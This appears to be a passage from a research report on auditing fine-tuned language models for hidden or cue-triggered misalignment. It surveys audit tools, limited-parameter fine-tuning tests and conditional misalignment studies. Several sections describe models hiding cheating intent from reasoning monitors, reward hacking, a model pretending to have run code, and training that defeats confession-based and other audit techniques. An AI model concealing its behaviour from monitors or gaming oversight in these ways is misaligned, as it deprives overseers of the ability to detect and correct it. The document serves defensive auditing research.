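The agent was never told how the models were trained, so the experiment did not measure how much this information would help an auditor choose a tool. The results suggest that it might help little. Text completion with a helper was the best tool overall, so an auditor who knew nothing about the training could choose it anyway. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations.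 Knowing that a model belonged to the hardest group could save the auditor from a harmful tool, but no other tool worked much better on that group.

Reading the training data would help an auditor far more than knowing the name of the method. When a behaviour was implanted by demonstration, half the training conversations showed it, so an auditor who read a few dozen would probably notice it.

### Giving the auditor more information

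Extra information does not always help an auditor, even when it is accurate. Some AuditBench agents read Petri's summaries, then tested for traits such as self-preservation and missed faults that ordinary conversation would have revealed. Agents auditing a model that cheated on coding tests saw sparse autoencoder features related to programming competitions, but still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

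Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested the effect of extra material directly. They used Petri, in which an auditor model invents scenarios for a target model and other models grade the result from 1 to 10. They tested four pairings of auditor and target for three behaviours, with about 20 runs per combination.

Some auditors received transcripts of the target model's answers on a related benchmark. Their scores for reward hacking rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. However, most of the increase also appeared when auditors received only the abstract of the benchmark's paper. A short explanation of what to look for was apparently more useful than examples of what the model had done. The increase disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently, and scores for sycophancy and compliance with harmful instructions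 did not change consistently.

Other auditors received a real codebase to make their scenarios more realistic. In the two pairings where reward hacking had been common enough for a drop to show, its scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Slater and colleagues suggest that such material might limit the auditor to one kind of scenario. None of this material was a training record, but a training record could have the same effect if an auditor tests only what the record covers.

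*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing audits with and without the training record. Auditors using conversational tests never found a model's hidden loyalty without knowing whom it favoured, and seldom found it even when they knew. However, a review of samples from the training data turned up suspicious examples.

### Testing a suspicion by fine-tuning

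An auditor who suspects a particular fault can also test for it without knowing when it appears. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model should relearn an existing behaviour more easily than it learns a new one. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. They then compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning:

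$$R = \frac{e(M_{t,p})}{e(M_{t,1})}$$

Here $e$ is a judge's score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour after $t$ training steps, and $M_{t,1}$ is the model after training with no restriction. Dividing by the unrestricted model's score adjusts for some behaviours being harder to learn than others.

Suppose the suspect model and a control model both score 80 after unrestricted training. When training is restricted to 5% of the weights, the suspect reaches 60 and the control reaches 16. The ratios of restricted to unrestricted score are 0.75 and 0.2, which suggests that the suspect already had the behaviour. The test can't separate the models if the fraction of weights is so small that neither learns anything, or so large that both learn the behaviour fully. In the experiments, the useful fractions were mostly between 3% and 25%.

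The team first trained five small Qwen models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One, for instance, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The team could not distinguish these models from harmless controls using ten kinds of prompt attack, but could with limited fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning examples never mentioned the lack of review.

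Limited fine-tuning also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model, Qwen3-14B. The seven had been trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, a combination that made nearly every tool fail on the larger AuditBench models. The comparison favours limited fine-tuning because the team selected models that clearly showed their behaviour and started with examples on a related subject, while the AuditBench agent had to find the subject itself. Still, the examples did not have to match the behaviour exactly. For a model that criticised specific AI laws, the team used answers that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment.

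The method also worked on a fault that nobody had implanted, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's occasional pretence of having run code. With 5% of the weights, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search of prompts had not found in the model.

To use the method, an auditor must already suspect a particular behaviour and have examples of it. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm, or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. It is also unclear what fraction of the weights works best. In one experiment, Gemma needed 15–25% of the weights to show as much emotional distress as after unrestricted training, but 5% was enough in another, so an auditor should try several fractions.

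The training record could suggest which behaviours to test and identify the parent model, which is the most natural control. An auditor who doesn't know the parent has to use an unrelated model, and a difference in ratio between the two models might reflect a difference in their general ability to learn.

### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Auditors have the strongest reason to ask for the training data when a fault appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* examines three common ways of reducing emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. All three made models look safe on standard questions, but some misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the training data.

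The simplest measure is to dilute the bad data with good data. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when asked about a fishing trip.

In another experiment, they mixed the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual eight test questions, either plainly or with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

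| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

On plain questions, without the Python format, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every share of insecure code up to 90% of the training data. A company that asked only these questions would have seen almost no difference between a model trained on a little insecure code and one trained on a lot.

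Training on good data afterwards worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or roughly ten out of 2,400. This was about ten times the rate without the format, so the remaining fault was real but small. Since the original insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, this model saw a larger proportion of bad data than the one trained on the 20% mixture, yet its conditional misalignment was about fifty times lower. The order of the stages therefore seems to matter more than the overall proportion, although the experiments weren't designed to test that.

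The third remedy is to change the training prompts so that they make the bad behaviour acceptable. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes. For GPT-4.1, that result depends on the test questions. When the questions included a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The note had hardly any effect on GPT-4o.

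Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, harmless system prompts could bring out misalignment, including one that called the model "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

A second inoculation experiment used a dataset that teaches GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a question asks for a particular format. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this almost to zero in most runs. When the researchers included the same instruction in testing, the rate rose to nearly 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back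 in many cases, apparently because it shares words with the original. After training with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer prompts triggered the persona, so the size of the problem is hard to predict.

These experiments used SFT, often on responses that another model had written. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own responses, the rate of misaligned answers after repeating the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning. Both changes bring the training closer to reinforcement learning, where Anthropic reported good results with inoculation. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning itself.

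### What knowing the cue saves

A short calculation shows how much an auditor gains by knowing the cue. Suppose a share $q$ of the test prompts contain it, and the model misbehaves on a share $r$ of those and never otherwise. The chance that $n$ prompts all miss the fault is $(1-qr)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - qr)}$$

If one random prompt in 1,000 contains the cue and $r$ is 22.3%, as for GPT-4o with 20% insecure code, $n$ is about 13,400. If the auditor knows the cue and puts it in every prompt, $q$ is 1 and $n$ is 12.

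| Model | Misbehaviour when the cue is present | Prompts needed, cue known | Prompts needed, cue in 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code mixed with good data | 22.3% | 12 | about 13,400 |
| Insecure code followed by good data | 0.41% | about 730 | about 730,000 |

An automated audit can easily send 13,400 prompts, so for the first model the record mainly saves work, including some of the work of reviewing results. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the random search produces about 13 false alarms along with three real cases, and someone has to tell them apart. The 12 targeted prompts would produce about three real cases and almost certainly no false alarms.

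The calculation assumes that the cue appears in the auditor's prompts. If the company tests only ordinary customer questions and the cue is a Python template, $q$ is zero and no number of those prompts will reveal the fault. If some of its customers paste in code, the company will find the fault after deployment.

The record can help even if it doesn't name the cue exactly. An auditor who can narrow the cue down to 100 possible formats and subjects can try 12 prompts with each, or 1,200 in total, which is still far fewer than 13,400. Without a record, an auditor can still make such a list by guessing from how people usually fine-tune models. That list will probably include code but is less likely to include fish.

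### Monitors used as training signals

A test also becomes less informative if the developer has trained the model to pass it. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers in every 10,000, and a monitor catches 90 of them. The developer penalises the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, and the alarms fall to nine. The model may be giving ten harmful answers, with the monitor still catching nine, or it may still be giving 100, worded so that the monitor catches only nine. Both changes earn the same reward, and the developer cannot tell them apart by counting alarms.

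In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped revealing the intention. An auditor who read its reasoning without knowing about the penalty could easily have judged it honest.

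Training against one test can also defeat others. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from the first auditing game, they used an automated questioner to obtain confessions and trained the model to avoid them. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the model's hidden objective. Two techniques that were not part of this training also stopped working. One made the model write the user's next message, and the other asked it to complete a third-person text about the assistant. The second had revealed the objective in 11.4% of samples from the original model.

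A tool that reads activations may still work in such cases. In the rebuilt model, one feature of a sparse autoencoder was active when the model exploited several different biases. But the researchers knew the secret when they found this feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know it.

The rules of Taylor and colleagues' game barred the team that made the models from optimising them against probes, but allowed it to teach them habits that it expected to confuse a probe. The double negatives did confuse a probe. Deception probes still gave clearly raised scores on Cedar, and the auditors would have done better in the first phase if they had trusted those probes. An auditor can expect similar help from a probe only if the developer has not trained against it.

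A contractor may train against a test without meaning to deceive anyone. If the company complains and sends its list of harmful requests, the contractor may well add those requests to the training data. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints by their score on the list has a similar but milder effect. The company should therefore withhold some test questions from the contractor. The auditor should ask which tests, judges and monitors influenced the training, including the choice of checkpoint.

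### Records to request

An auditor should use the training record to decide what to test first, but keep part of the budget for tests unrelated to it. The record may be incomplete because the contractor forgot something or didn't know about it, and an auditor who follows it can overlook faults it doesn't cover. The table starts with the records likely to change the audit most.

| Record | What it changes in the audit |
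|---|---|
| The fine-tuning data, or a random sample from every source | The auditor can look for harmful examples and write test prompts that copy the data's subjects, formats and languages. |
| System prompts and templates used in training, including inoculation prompts | The auditor repeats the tests with each prompt, with similar ones and with ones that say the opposite. |
| Monitors, judges and tests that influenced the training | The auditor gives good results on these little weight and relies on tests of a different kind. |
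| The starting checkpoint | The auditor can compare test scores with the parent's and use the parent as the control in limited fine-tuning. |
| The order of the stages and the amount of data in each | If harmless training followed suspect data, the auditor plans for hundreds of prompts per cue instead of a dozen. |
| The scoring rule used in reinforcement learning | The auditor looks for ways to score well without doing the task and checks whether the model uses them. |
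| Faults that the contractor found and tried to remove | The auditor fine-tunes on examples of each fault to see whether the model relearns it unusually fast. |
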